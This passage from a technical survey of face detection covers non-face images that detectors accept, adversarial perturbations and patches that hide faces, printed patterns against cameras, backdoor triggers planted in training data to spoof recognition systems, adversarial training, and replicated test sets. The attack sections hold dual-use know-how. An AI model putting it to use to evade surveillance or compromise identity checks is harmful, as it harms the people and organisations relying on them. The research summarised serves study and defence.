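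Whether a run produces a face depends largely on chance. Machado and colleagues used the same search method and encoding in all 90 runs, but with each of the three detectors, some runs produced a face and most did not. An image from a single run, recognisable or not, is therefore weak evidence about a detector.

The search method also influences how easily people can see the face in images that the Viola-Jones detector accepts. Before McCoyd and Wagner settled on random changes, they tried a method closer to gradient ascent on the same detector. It measured how sensitive the detector was to each small region of the image and erased the least important regions first. This left just the key features, and people could easily recognise the face. Random changes produced images that the detector also accepted but in which the face was hard to see.

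Encoding affects how high the scores get, as the ImageNet results show, but it does not explain why the images were unrecognisable. People who bred images from the same kind of formula, choosing the ones they liked, produced recognisable objects. Such pictures were therefore possible with this encoding, but a search guided by the network's scores did not find them.

How much the non-faces in the training set matter is hardest to judge, because no published experiment seems to have varied only those and then compared the images by eye. There is some weak evidence from the dlib detector. Its training penalises it for responding to a face that is off-centre in the window, so its non-faces include parts of faces and badly framed ones. A detector trained this way has to respond to the arrangement of a whole face. When a programmer used gradient descent to find images with the lowest response,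 the results often still showed faces, but off-centre. However, the programmer also rotated the images between steps, worked on single units inside the network and showed only a selection of the results, and any of these could have made the faces clearer.

A developer could settle the question for the running example by training the same network twice, once with CIFAR-10 as the non-faces and once with a much more varied set that includes patterns, drawings and pieces of faces. The developer would run the same search against both networks, starting from the same 50 random images. People would then say whether they saw a face in each resulting image, without knowing which network it came from. The search would probably produce fewer recognisable faces with the CIFAR-10 version, because its training data contains almost nothing that would lower the score of an abstract pattern, but that is a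 guess.

### False faces that detectors find by accident

Detectors also accept non-faces that nobody designed. Natsume, Inoue and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Fake Faces*, ran a Viola-Jones detector and a neural-network detector over large collections of photographs and kept the detections in which a program that labels every pixel found no part of a person. These false faces, many of which look nothing like a face, numbered 26,006 from Viola-Jones and 77,885 from the neural network.

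Natsume and colleagues then trained a network to separate these false faces from ordinary objects, without using any real faces. In a test on real faces from CelebA, the network recognised 99.7 percent after training on the Viola-Jones errors and 99.9 percent after training on the neural network's errors. They concluded that a detector finds similar features in false and real faces. Image generators that they trained on the false faces support this to some extent, since they produced pictures with something like eyes, a mouth and the outline of a face.

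The near-perfect scores are less convincing than they seem. The false faces came from ImageNet and the scene-photograph collection Places365, the real faces from CelebA, and the ordinary objects from MS COCO. A network could therefore have done well on the test by learning to recognise COCO images and calling everything else a face. The team had also selected the test faces with a face detector and used detectors to make sure that the ordinary objects triggered no detection, so a network that merely imitated a detector would have scored close to 100 percent.

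People make the opposite error when they see faces in electrical sockets, clouds and burnt toast, which psychologists call pareidolia. In the 2018 study, the Viola-Jones detector found a face in 1.06 percent of 1,313 such images, hardly more than the 0.84 percent for images without faces. The neural-network detector found faces in 7.09 percent of the pareidolia images and 1.83 percent of the images without faces. Both detectors found about 87 percent of real faces.

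Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Seeing Faces in Things*, using 5,000 images and RetinaFace, a modern detector trained on about 13,000 varied photographs of people. They retrained two versions of RetinaFace on different kinds of images and measured average precision, which is 100 percent for a perfect detector of these illusory faces.

| Images used for retraining | Smaller version | Larger version |
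|---|---|---|
| Human faces (for comparison) | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces in objects | 33.9% | 27.1% |

Hamilton and colleagues write that animal faces closed around half of the gap between the first and last rows. That is true of the larger version, but the smaller one closed only about 30 percent of the gap. They suggest that people see faces in objects partly because human ancestors had to notice animals as well as each other. The LFW/CIFAR-10 classifier is instead trained to reject animals, with thousands of cats, dogs and horses among its non-faces. That might make it less likely to accept a socket as a face, but nobody has tested this.

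They also proposed a simple model of when random patterns look like a face. Suppose that a face needs four features (two eyes, a nose and a mouth), each in its own region. If each kind of feature turns up at random, λ times per region on average, the chance that a region contains exactly one of the right kind is λe^(−λ), and the chance that it contains none of the other three kinds is e^(−3λ). Multiplying these gives λe^(−4λ) for one region, and for all four regions

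P(face) = λ⁴e^(−16λ)

The share of patterns that look like a face is highest at λ = 0.25, at about 1 in 14,000. It falls to about 1 in 360,000 at λ = 0.05, when the image is nearly empty, and to about 1 in 9 million at λ = 1, when the image is crowded.

Hamilton and colleagues tested the prediction on noise images that ranged from smooth blotches to fine grain. Both people and the retrained detectors found the most faces at a middle level of detail. Television static is very fine noise, so a developer who tests a detector only on static is using images that are unlikely to trigger it.

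### A test from 2026

Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, tested RetinaFace and several vision-language models on the same images. RetinaFace detected a face in about 1 percent of the face-like objects, so it still rarely makes the human mistake of seeing faces in objects. The vision-language models had to label each picture as a human face, an animal face, a cartoon face, an alien face or none of these. Two of them, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, chose "human" for about half of the objects that people had described as looking non-human.

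To test whether these answers depended on the face-like arrangement, Chen and colleagues also showed the models versions of the images without it. In one version they cut the region into 64 tiles and shuffled them, and in another they filled the region with its average colour. They used photographs from LFW as examples of real faces. The table gives the share of "human" answers.

| Model | Face-like object | Other part of the photograph | Shuffled tiles | Plain colour |
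|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59% | 12% | 25% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51% | 52% | 59% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 19% | 28% | 86% | 31% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL both labelled every LFW photograph "human", but Qwen2-VL also labelled every plain patch of colour "human", so their equal scores on LFW do not show that they recognise faces equally well. CLIP assigned the label "human" to shuffled tiles more often than to real faces.

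The wording of the question had a large effect. When Chen and colleagues listed only the category names, without describing each as a kind of face, the share of plain patches that Qwen2-VL called human fell from 100 percent to zero. The models tested were also small, well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, and they answered a multiple-choice question rather than locating faces. The experiment is a good reason to include structureless images in a test, but it doesn't show that current face detectors accept them.

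### Verification systems that match CIFAR-10 pictures

CIFAR-10 pictures have also fooled face verification systems. A verification network converts each picture into a list of numbers, often 512 of them, which defines a direction in a space with that many dimensions. Two pictures count as a match if the angle between their directions is small enough. The network has no output for "not a face", because an earlier step is supposed to have found a face already.

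Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, made artificial portraits that such a system matches to a chosen target picture. They used the system to measure how similar the target was to each of 100 reference faces. They then used these scores to combine the directions of the reference faces into one as close as possible to the target's, and generated a face from it with another network.

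A short calculation shows why this can work. The closest combination of *k* independent directions has an expected squared cosine of *k*/*d* with a random target direction in *d* dimensions, whether or not the target represents a face. With *k* = 100 and *d* = 512, that is 0.195, so the cosine is typically about 0.44, which exceeds the match threshold of 0.34 or lower that many systems use.

When Kim and colleagues used CIFAR-10 pictures as targets, the attack succeeded between 16 and 76 percent of the time, depending on the verification network, the network that generated the portraits and the threshold. With pictures made of random pixels, it succeeded 61 to 99.7 percent of the time. An attack counted as successful only if the portrait also showed a trait chosen in advance, so portraits may have matched their targets more often than these rates indicate.

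This does not test face detection. The portrait does show a face, and a working detector would reject the CIFAR-10 picture before it reached the verification network. But if the detector makes a mistake, the verification network is unlikely to correct it, because it compares a picture of a truck to people's faces the same way it compares a portrait to them.

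## Experiments that alter real photographs or scenes

An adversarial perturbation can make a detector miss a plainly visible face by changing the photograph's pixels so slightly that people may not notice. Researchers have also fooled detectors by placing printed patterns in front of a camera and by tampering with training data. Nearly all the detectors in these experiments did well on ordinary photographs, so a good score on an ordinary test does not rule out such failures.

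### What an attacker knows and changes

The results depend heavily on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's design and weights. In a gray-box attack, the attacker knows the design but not the weights, as when a company has retrained a public detector on its own photographs. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most see the detector's output.

Attackers also differ in what they can change.

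| What the attacker changes | Usual limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All the pixels of an image file | Each value may change only slightly | Portraits that someone alters before posting them online |
| One area of an image file | Any change, but only inside that area | A patch pasted over the forehead |
| An object in front of the camera | What a printer can produce and a camera can record | A pattern on a face mask |
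| The training data | The share of images that the attacker can alter | A data set from an outside supplier |

A white-box attack that hides a face usually runs gradient ascent in reverse. The program starts from a photograph and uses the gradient, the set of rises calculated for all the pixels, to lower the score:

new *x*ᵢ = old *x*ᵢ − η × sign(rise in *d* per unit of *x*ᵢ)

The symbols are the same as for gradient ascent, but this version uses only the sign of each rise, +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the same amount, in the direction that lowers the score. After each step, the program reduces any change that exceeds the limit to the limit. With a limit of 20 brightness levels, a pixel value that began at 120 must stay between 100 and 140. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the one-step version of this method along with their argument about linear scores.

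The LFW/CIFAR-10 classifier gives one score per picture, so an attack has only one number to lower. Nobody appears to have tried such an attack, but results for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks suggest that it would be easy. Bose and Aarabi (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization*, cite an attack that makes such networks misclassify more than 99.8 percent of pictures. A full detector is a harder target because it scores many overlapping boxes around the same face and still reports the face if any box keeps a high score. An attack therefore has to lower all the scores together.

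### Perturbations that hide faces

Bose and Aarabi attacked Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector that they had trained on WIDER FACE, a large collection of photographs with faces of many sizes and poses. They trained a second network, called a generator, to produce a perturbation for any photograph, rather than computing each one separately. During training, the generator was penalised for large changes to the photograph and for candidate boxes that the detector still labelled as faces.

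In a test of the attack on 600 photographs from the 300-W collection, the detector found 597 faces in the originals and 3 in the altered versions. This was with a detection threshold of 0.7, and lowering it to 0.5 recovered only five more faces. The generator took 1.21 seconds to process 1,000 images. Training the generator requires access to the detector, but an attacker who has a trained generator no longer needs the detector's weights.

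Each photograph in that test had been cropped to a single face. In *Using LIP to Gloss Over Faces in Single-Stage Face Detection Networks* (2018), Yang, Wiliem and colleagues found that many faces in one photograph are harder to hide from a detector. They attacked a one-stage detector that had 25 parts, each for a different size of face, and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 20 of 255 levels. The detector normally found 95.7 percent of the 5,171 faces in the FDDB collection. After an ordinary gradient attack on each whole photograph, it still found 44.1 percent.

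When an attack alters a photograph to hide several nearby faces from a detector, the change that hides one face can disrupt the change that hides its neighbour. Yang and colleagues showed this by pasting copies of a face into a blank image. The attack always hid a single copy, but it hid only 18.3 percent of the faces when 81 copies were close together. They then computed a separate change for each face and confined it to a small square around that face. This hid over 90 percent of the 81 copies and cut the detection rate on the FDDB photographs to about 5 percent. It was less effective on photographs from WIDER FACE, some of which show large crowds. Among the faces that WIDER FACE classes as easy, the detector still found at least 26.5 percent, down from 92.4 percent before the attack.

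Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight*, wanted to protect people from face-swapped videos, whose makers use detectors to collect thousands of pictures of a victim's face. Their attack therefore tried to hide real faces and also to create false detections that would spoil the collection. They measured the result as

score = (true detections − false detections) / real faces

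A perfect detector scores 1. On 909 photographs from WIDER FACE, the attack lowered one Faster R-CNN detector's score from 0.81 to about −5, meaning false detections outnumbered true ones by about five for every real face. Random noise left the score at 0.81.

They limited the mean squared change per pixel value to 0.00005. If the values run from 0 to 1, this is a typical change of about 2 out of 255 brightness levels. They had left out faces that were very small, heavily occluded or unusually oriented, so faces were easier to detect in these photographs than in the full collection.

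Li and colleagues also compared their attack with Bose and Aarabi's, which they found left visible marks on the skin, though Bose and Aarabi had called its changes largely imperceptible. Bose and Aarabi had published no code, so Li and colleagues had to rebuild the attack from its description. The marks may come from differences between the rebuilt version and the original.

### Other detectors, compression and blur

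A perturbation made for one detector often has much less effect on another. Li and colleagues tested this with four detectors. The table gives each detector's name, followed by the name of its base network, the part that extracts features from the image. All the numbers are scores calculated with the formula above.

| Perturbation made for | Faster R-CNN (VGG16) | Faster R-CNN (ResNet101) | PyramidBox (ResNet50) | SFD (VGG16) |
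|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN (VGG16) | −4.98 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet101) | 0.66 | −7.98 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| PyramidBox (ResNet50) | 0.71 | 0.74 | −19.18 | 0.78 |
| SFD (VGG16) | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −9.40 |

Li and colleagues concluded that a perturbation made for one detector barely works on others. This fits the results for the two detectors with ResNet base networks, but the perturbation made for SFD lowered the score of the VGG16 version of Faster R-CNN from 0.81 to 0.02. SFD also uses VGG16 as its base network. Retraining a detector also offers little protection. When Li and colleagues retrained the VGG16 version of Faster R-CNN with additional photographs, a variant of their attack on the original version lowered the retrained detector's score from 0.84 to −2.11.

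An attacker can also compute one perturbation against several detectors at once. Li and colleagues computed one against all four detectors and tested it on three others, whose scores fell from between 0.87 and 0.94 to between −0.26 and −1.72. The change was somewhat easier to see than in the single-detector attacks. Similarity to the original, where 1 means identical, was 0.91, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for those attacks. The three new detectors also used VGG16 or ResNet50 as base networks, so the test shows little about detectors with a very different design.

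Compressing the altered photographs removes some of the alterations' effect. When Bose and Aarabi saved theirs as JPEG files at a quality of 75, the share of faces found rose from 0.5 to 5 percent. At very low quality, the detector found most of the faces again. Compression also weakened Li and colleagues' attack, though more slowly for the two VGG16 detectors than for the others. Strong blurring removed nearly all of that attack's effect.

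These results don't show that compression is a reliable defence. Neither team appears to have designed its perturbations to survive compression, whereas McCoyd and Wagner designed theirs to survive a webcam's blur and noise. An attacker who expects JPEG compression could account for it when computing the perturbation.

### One patch for many faces

A patch can change pixels by any amount, but only within a small area. Yang, Wei and colleagues, in *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (2020), looked for a single patch that would hide any face from a detector. They kept the detector's weights fixed, pasted the same square onto every face in the training photographs and adjusted its pixels to lower the detector's scores for the boxes around those faces. The square covered about a quarter of each box and sat near the top.

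A face counted as found only if its score was above 0.99. The table gives results for one of the paper's detectors, a one-stage design called SLN, on the easy faces in WIDER FACE. The three patches optimised for other detectors test whether the attack transfers.

| Patch | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 99.0% |
| Random noise, not optimised | 54.9% | 99.1% |
| Picture of a parachute, not optimised | 51.8% | 99.1% |
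| Photographs of faces, not optimised (three tried) | 30.2–39.5% | 51.8–98.4% |
| Optimised for SLN, starting from noise | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Optimised for SSD | 29.9% | 42.5% |
| Optimised for RetinaNet | 28.7% | 37.4% |
| Optimised for Faster R-CNN | 3.8% | 32.9% |

Covering part of the face with a patch of random noise lowers recall by almost 20 points, to 54.9 percent. Optimising the patch lowers it further, to 2.7 percent.

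The evidence that patches transfer between detectors is weaker than the paper suggests. The patches made for SSD and RetinaNet lowered SLN's recall to just under 30 percent, but one of the ordinary photographs of a face lowered it almost as much. Only the patch made for Faster R-CNN had nearly the same effect as the one made for SLN itself, and that version of Faster R-CNN used SLN as its first stage. All these tests used patches pasted in digitally.

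The search rewarded patches only for lowering the detectors' scores on the real faces, yet the patches came to look like faces. This happened with four kinds of detector, whether the search began with noise or an image of a lemon, a ship or a parachute. The detectors reported the finished patches as faces, which explains the low precision.

One possible explanation is that a detector learns to give low scores to boxes that frame a face badly. A small, distinct face on the forehead could make the box around the real face look badly placed. Ordinary photographs of faces hid more faces than noise did, which fits this explanation, but the experiment didn't test it. Yang and colleagues then changed the search so that it also lowered the patch's own face score. The new patches no longer looked like faces, and they hid fewer faces. The most effective one left a recall of 20.6 percent.

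### In front of a camera

Most people who want to evade a surveillance camera can't edit its image files, so they would need a physical object whose pattern still fools the detector when distance, angle and light change. Researchers find such patterns with a method called Expectation over Transformation, which averages the detector's score over many simulated views and optimises that average.

*Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system* (2019) applied this to MTCNN, a widely used detector made of three small networks run in sequence. The second and third networks process only the image windows that pass the first, so the researchers attacked only the first. They printed black-and-white patterns, attached them to people's cheeks or to a surgical mask, and filmed the people at close, medium and long range. They concluded that the patterns can defeat MTCNN in real conditions,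 but not reliably on people whose pictures weren't used to compute the patterns. The cheek patterns are better evidence than the mask patterns, because a mask also covers the nose and mouth, which could cause some misses.

More recent physical attacks have mostly targeted detectors of whole people. *PBCAT* (2025) describes clothes with repeating or camouflage-like patterns that can hide the wearer from leading detectors. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), patches that people wore were most effective when seen straight on from 1 to 1.5 metres away, and still worked, though less well, at an angle of 30 degrees. Cameras in shops and streets are often farther away than 1.5 metres. These results may not carry over to faces, which have much less room for a pattern than a coat does.

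### Triggers planted during training

An attacker who can alter the training data can plant a weakness in the detector instead of searching for one after training. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection*, pasted a square of coloured noise with a blue border into some of the training photographs and labelled it as a face. Their detector, RetinaFace, scores 16,800 candidate boxes per photograph. It learned to find real faces and also to report the square, called a trigger, as a face.

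Le Roux and colleagues altered 5 percent of the training images, using a noise pattern at 30 percent opacity as the trigger. The detector then found triggers with an average precision of 96.7 percent. For real faces the figure was 98.5 percent, the same as without the tampering. A smaller version of RetinaFace gave similar results, and so did a trigger made of faint waves. With 1 percent of the images altered, the attack still sometimes worked but was much less reliable, especially with small or faint triggers. When the researchers printed triggers on white paper and held them in front of a camera, the detector consistently reported a face.

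Planted triggers are the clearest evidence that a detector can pass an ordinary test and still label an obvious non-face as a face. A trigger works as a shortcut feature, like LFW's black borders, but someone adds it deliberately. A held-out test set can't reveal it because clean test images don't contain the trigger.

In a related study, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested whether a false face can get through a complete face recognition system. After detection, such a system checks that the face belongs to a live person rather than a printed photograph, and then compares it with the faces on file. In the scenario they studied, an insider registers while carrying the trigger, and an attacker with the same trigger later tries to pass as the insider. The success rate for the whole system is

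detected as a face × accepted as live × matched to the insider

The attacks succeeded even when they tampered with only the detector. With false faces, the success rate reached 71.8 percent for the wave pattern and 58.1 percent for the noise square. A second type of trigger made the detector misplace the eyes, nose and mouth of a real face, so the system rotated the face wrongly before checking it. This attack succeeded up to 93.4 percent of the time. The live-person check and the comparison network were not trained on such distorted faces, which may be why they accepted them so often.

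Le Roux and colleagues recommend checking for planted triggers by comparing a detector's results with those of a second, independently trained detector. The second detector is unlikely to have learned the same trigger unless both developers used the same altered data.

### Why small changes have large effects

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that many tiny effects add up in a nearly linear network, but this does little to explain which patterns a network responds to. Researchers have proposed two other explanations that address this question.

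One explanation is that altered images lie just outside the range of natural images, where training never constrained the network. Bose and Aarabi suggest that JPEG compression might help by moving an altered image back towards the natural ones. Their test gives this explanation little support, because the detector found only a few of the faces again after moderate compression. Even if it had found them all, the result would be ambiguous, because compression also erases fine pixel changes of any kind.

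Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT proposed a different explanation in 2019, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that images contain patterns that people don't notice but that really predict the label, and that small changes to an image can reverse these patterns. Training a network only for accuracy does nothing to stop it from using them.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 as follows:

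1. They trained an ordinary network.
2. For every training picture, they picked one of the ten classes at random and computed a small change that made the network choose it. A picture of a dog might now count as a cat, though it still looked like a dog.
3. They labelled each altered picture with the new class, so that to a person most of the labels looked wrong.
4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

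The new network classified about 63 percent of normal pictures correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. It can't have learned to do this from the visible objects, because the labels had been chosen without regard to them. In a harder version, Ilyas and colleagues gave every picture in a class the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible objects would learn the wrong answers. The new network still classified about 44 percent of normal pictures correctly.

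The experiment is strong evidence that some perturbations, though not necessarily all, contain patterns useful for classifying ordinary pictures. It doesn't show that the visible object is unimportant, since a network trained normally gets about 95 percent right.

The evidence is mixed on whether face detectors trained on the same photographs learn the same fragile patterns. If they did, perturbations made to fool one detector should transfer well to the others. All four detectors that Li and colleagues tested had been trained on WIDER FACE, but perturbations transferred strongly only between two that shared a base network. The fragile patterns a detector learns may therefore depend on its design as well as its data. Or the attack may have fitted each perturbation so closely to one detector that it missed what the detectors had in common.

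The explanation fits the LFW/CIFAR-10 classifier particularly well. Slight differences in sharpness or compression between the two collections would predict the label, and an attacker could easily alter them without anyone noticing. An attack might then work by giving an LFW photograph the fine texture of a CIFAR-10 picture without changing the eyes or mouth.

A developer could check this with a version of the MIT experiment. The developer would alter every LFW photograph until the classifier labeled it a non-face and every CIFAR-10 picture until the classifier labeled it a face, then train a new network on the altered images with these swapped labels. A network that had learned from the visible content would misclassify almost all normal test images, so one that classified most of them correctly must have learned mainly from patterns that people can't see.

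### Adversarial training

The main defence is to train on altered images. In ordinary training, the goal is a low average penalty on the training images as they are. In adversarial training, the goal is a low average penalty on the worst version of each image within a set limit:

choose the weights that minimise the average of [largest penalty for *x* + δ, where every |δᵢ| ≤ ε]

Here *x* is a training image with its correct label, δ is the change and ε is the limit on its size. For each batch of images, the program uses the gradient to search for harmful changes, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered images correctly. It repeats the search throughout training because old changes may no longer work once the weights are different. The search only approximates the worst case, and with ten steps per search, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation.

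It also tends to make the network less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel (2026) measured this loss of accuracy in *VanillaBench* for 186 models from a public ranking of defended networks. The third column gives average accuracy on unaltered images, and the fourth gives average accuracy under a standard set of four attacks. The last column compares the defended models' accuracy on unaltered images with that of normally trained networks of the same or a similar design.

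| Images and limit per pixel value | Models | Unaltered | Under attack | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, published in July 2026, correctly classified 93.6 percent of unaltered pictures and 75.28 percent of attacked ones. The best normally trained network correctly classified 99.5 percent of unaltered pictures, so the robust model made almost 13 times as many errors on them. Part of that difference comes from the networks' designs. The CIFAR-10 models in the comparison date from 2018 to 2024, and newer ones may do better.

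Even the best of these models misclassifies about a quarter of attacked pictures, and its score under attack applies only when each pixel value changes by at most 8 of 255 levels. A patch changes the pixels it covers by more than that. *PBCAT* therefore proposes a form of adversarial training for object detectors that includes patches.

The attacks on face detectors described in this section all targeted detectors without adversarial training, so they don't show whether it would protect them. The CIFAR-10 figures don't show this either, because a CIFAR-10 network gives one answer per picture, whereas a face detector has to reject thousands of boxes in every photograph. Even a slight loss of accuracy on non-faces could make the detector useless. A useful test would report false alarms and missed faces both on ordinary photographs and under attack. The attacker would also have to compute new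 perturbations for the retrained detector, since reusing the old ones would make the defence look better than it is.

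## Tests of detectors on newly collected photographs

Unaltered photographs can also be harder for a network than the images in its test set. Researchers measure this by testing trained networks on new photographs, sometimes from the same source as the training images and sometimes from very different sources.

### Collecting CIFAR-10 a second time

By 2018, developers had been comparing networks on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, built a new test set, known as CIFAR-10.1, and tried to make it as similar to the original as possible:

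1. They looked up the search term for each CIFAR-10 picture in 80 Million Tiny Images and listed the 25 most common terms in each class. These 250 terms account for more than 95 percent of CIFAR-10. Some are unexpected. The most common term for airplanes is "stealth bomber".
2. One researcher played the part of the student labellers. This person looked at the CIFAR-10 pictures for a term, then picked new ones from the unused pictures for the same term, following Krizhevsky's instructions.
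3. A second researcher checked about 9,000 candidates and threw out any that were unclear or broke the rules.
4. They drew about 2,000 pictures with the same mix of search terms as CIFAR-10, leaving out near-duplicates of each other and of CIFAR-10 pictures.

They ran no networks on the pictures until the set was complete, so they could not have favoured pictures that networks get wrong.

All 30 classifiers that they tested did worse on the new pictures. Common designs such as ResNet fell from about 93 percent to about 85, which means that they made roughly twice as many errors. The ranking hardly changed, however. After adding newer networks, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, found that a straight line fits the results well. In percent, it is

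new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

Each point that a network gained on the original test set was therefore worth about 1.7 points on the new one.

### Overfitting or slightly harder pictures

One possible cause of the drop is overfitting to the test set. Developers try many designs and keep those that score best on the same 10,000 pictures, so some of the chosen designs may work better on those pictures than on others. If this were the main cause, the newest networks should have gained little on new pictures, because they followed the longest period of selection. They gained more than expected, so Recht and colleagues consider overfitting an unlikely explanation. They concede that overfitting could still have lowered every network's score by about the same number of points, which their comparison would not reveal.

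They also ruled out several other causes. The margin of error with 2,000 pictures is only about one point, and near-duplicates in the original test set explain at most one point more. Retuning the training settings of one network raised its score on the new pictures only from 85.25 to 85.84 percent.

The remaining explanation is a slight distribution shift, meaning that the new pictures are a little harder. When Recht and colleagues added half of the new pictures to the training set, accuracy on the other half rose only from 84.9 percent to between 85.1 and 85.4 percent. This seems to count against a shift, but they added only 1,010 pictures to 50,000, so a large gain was unlikely either way.

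A simple model shows how slightly harder pictures could produce this pattern. Suppose that each network has a skill *s*, that the difficulty of the pictures follows a bell curve with average *m*, and that a network is more likely to be right the further its skill exceeds a picture's difficulty. In suitable units,

accuracy = Φ(*s* − *m*)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Raising *m* by the same amount for everyone costs a weak network many points and a strong one few. The last column of the table shows what the model predicts if *m* rises by 0.45, a value chosen to fit these results.

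| Classifier | Original test set | CIFAR-10.1 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 85.6% |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 73.0% |

The model fits well but doesn't explain what makes the new pictures harder. The cause seems to affect networks but not people, whose average accuracy was about the same on the new and original pictures.

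An experiment with ImageNet shows how much the choice of pictures can affect test scores. Recht and colleagues collected new photographs and asked at least ten crowd workers whether each one showed the intended object. They then made three test sets from the same pool and checked the labels by hand. In the set where workers had accepted the average picture 73 percent of the time, networks scored 11.8 points lower than on the original ImageNet test. The networks scored 3.2 points lower when the average was 85 percent, and 2.1 points higher when it was 93 percent.

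The 73 percent set was meant to match the original, whose pictures averaged 71 percent. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that it did not, because ten votes per picture are too few. A picture that only half of all workers would accept gets eight or more votes out of ten about 5 percent of the time. The new pool contained many unclear pictures, so some got in by luck. When 40 workers judged each picture, the average acceptance rate was 85.2 percent for the original set and 80.7 percent for the new one. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained, down from 11.7.

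This correction doesn't apply directly to CIFAR-10.1, because two people chose its pictures by eye rather than by counting votes. They may still have been slightly more lenient than the original students.

CIFAR-10.1 would be an easy test for the LFW/CIFAR-10 classifier, which only has to reject the pictures, not name what they show. The new pictures, like those in CIFAR-10, come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so a network that had only learned to recognise CIFAR-10 would probably reject them correctly.

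### News photographs with hand-marked faces

The Face Detection Data Set and Benchmark (FDDB), which LFW's creators published in 2010, is a much better test for the other half of the training data. It uses photographs from the same Berkeley news collection as LFW. Jain and Learned-Miller explain in *FDDB* that they could not use the faces already marked in that collection, because a face detector had selected them. A test on those faces would favour detectors that behave like that one.

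They therefore selected 3,527 photographs in date order, removed 682 near-duplicates and had annotators mark the faces in the remaining 2,845. They left out faces less than 20 pixels high or wide and told the annotators to reject any in which neither eye was visible. That left 5,171 faces, including some in profile, out of focus or partly covered.

To score a detector, one has to decide when a detection counts as correct. FDDB uses the overlap between the detected area and the marked face:

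overlap = area inside both / area inside at least one

In the simpler of its two scoring methods, a detection counts if the overlap is more than 0.5. Suppose a marked face and a detection are both 100-by-100-pixel squares. If the detection is 30 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 7,000 / 13,000, or 0.54, and the face counts as found. If it is 50 pixels off, the overlap is 0.33, and the result counts as both a missed face and a false alarm. Each face can match only one detection, so a second report of the same face also counts as a false alarm.

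Jain and Learned-Miller tested three older detectors, including the OpenCV version of Viola-Jones. On earlier test sets, such detectors had found 90 percent of the faces with fewer than 100 false alarms. The three did much worse on FDDB, partly because they were designed for frontal faces.

A developer could use FDDB to study how the Viola-Jones filter in LFW affects a network trained on it. They would remove any photographs that LFW also used, run the same Viola-Jones detector on the rest, divide the marked faces into those it finds and those it misses, and prepare both groups like LFW images. Suppose the LFW/CIFAR-10 classifier accepts 98 percent of the faces that Viola-Jones finds and 60 percent of those it misses. A difference in source can't explain this gap, because both groups come from the same news collection. But the missed faces might be harder for any detector, so the developer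 should also test a network trained on unfiltered faces. If that network's gap is much smaller, the filter probably caused the classifier's larger gap.

### What average precision measures

Results on later face collections usually come as average precision rather than accuracy. To calculate it, one sorts all of a detector's reports by score, from highest to lowest, and goes down the list. At each report that is a real face, one notes the precision so far. Faces that the detector never reports count as zero. The average over all the faces is the average precision. (Some benchmarks smooth the values first.)

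For example, suppose a test has four faces and a detector makes six reports. From highest score to lowest, the reports are a face, a face, a false alarm, a face and two more false alarms. The precision is 1/1 at the first face, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The detector misses the fourth face, which counts as 0, so its average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 69 percent.

Unlike accuracy, average precision doesn't count the thousands of empty windows that a detector correctly rejects, and it doesn't depend on a single threshold. But it can hide false alarms. If the detector in the example raised another thousand false alarms, all with lower scores than the third face, its average precision would still be 69 percent. So a developer also needs to know how many false alarms the detector raises at the threshold the product will use.

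Precision, the share of a detector's reports that are real faces, depends on how common faces are, just as it does among the windows of a single photograph. If a detector found 90 percent of faces and made one false alarm in every two photographs, its precision would be 77 percent on FDDB, which has 1.8 faces per photograph. It would be 96 percent on WIDER FACE, which has 12 faces per photograph, but only 15 percent on a private collection with one face in every ten photographs.

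### From easy faces to hard ones

WIDER FACE has become the standard benchmark for overall performance, according to *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* (2022). Yang, Luo and colleagues (*WIDER FACE*, 2015) collected its 32,203 photographs by searching Google and Bing for 60 kinds of event, such as parades, and marked 393,703 faces. Half of the faces are between 10 and 50 pixels high, compared with 8 percent in FDDB.

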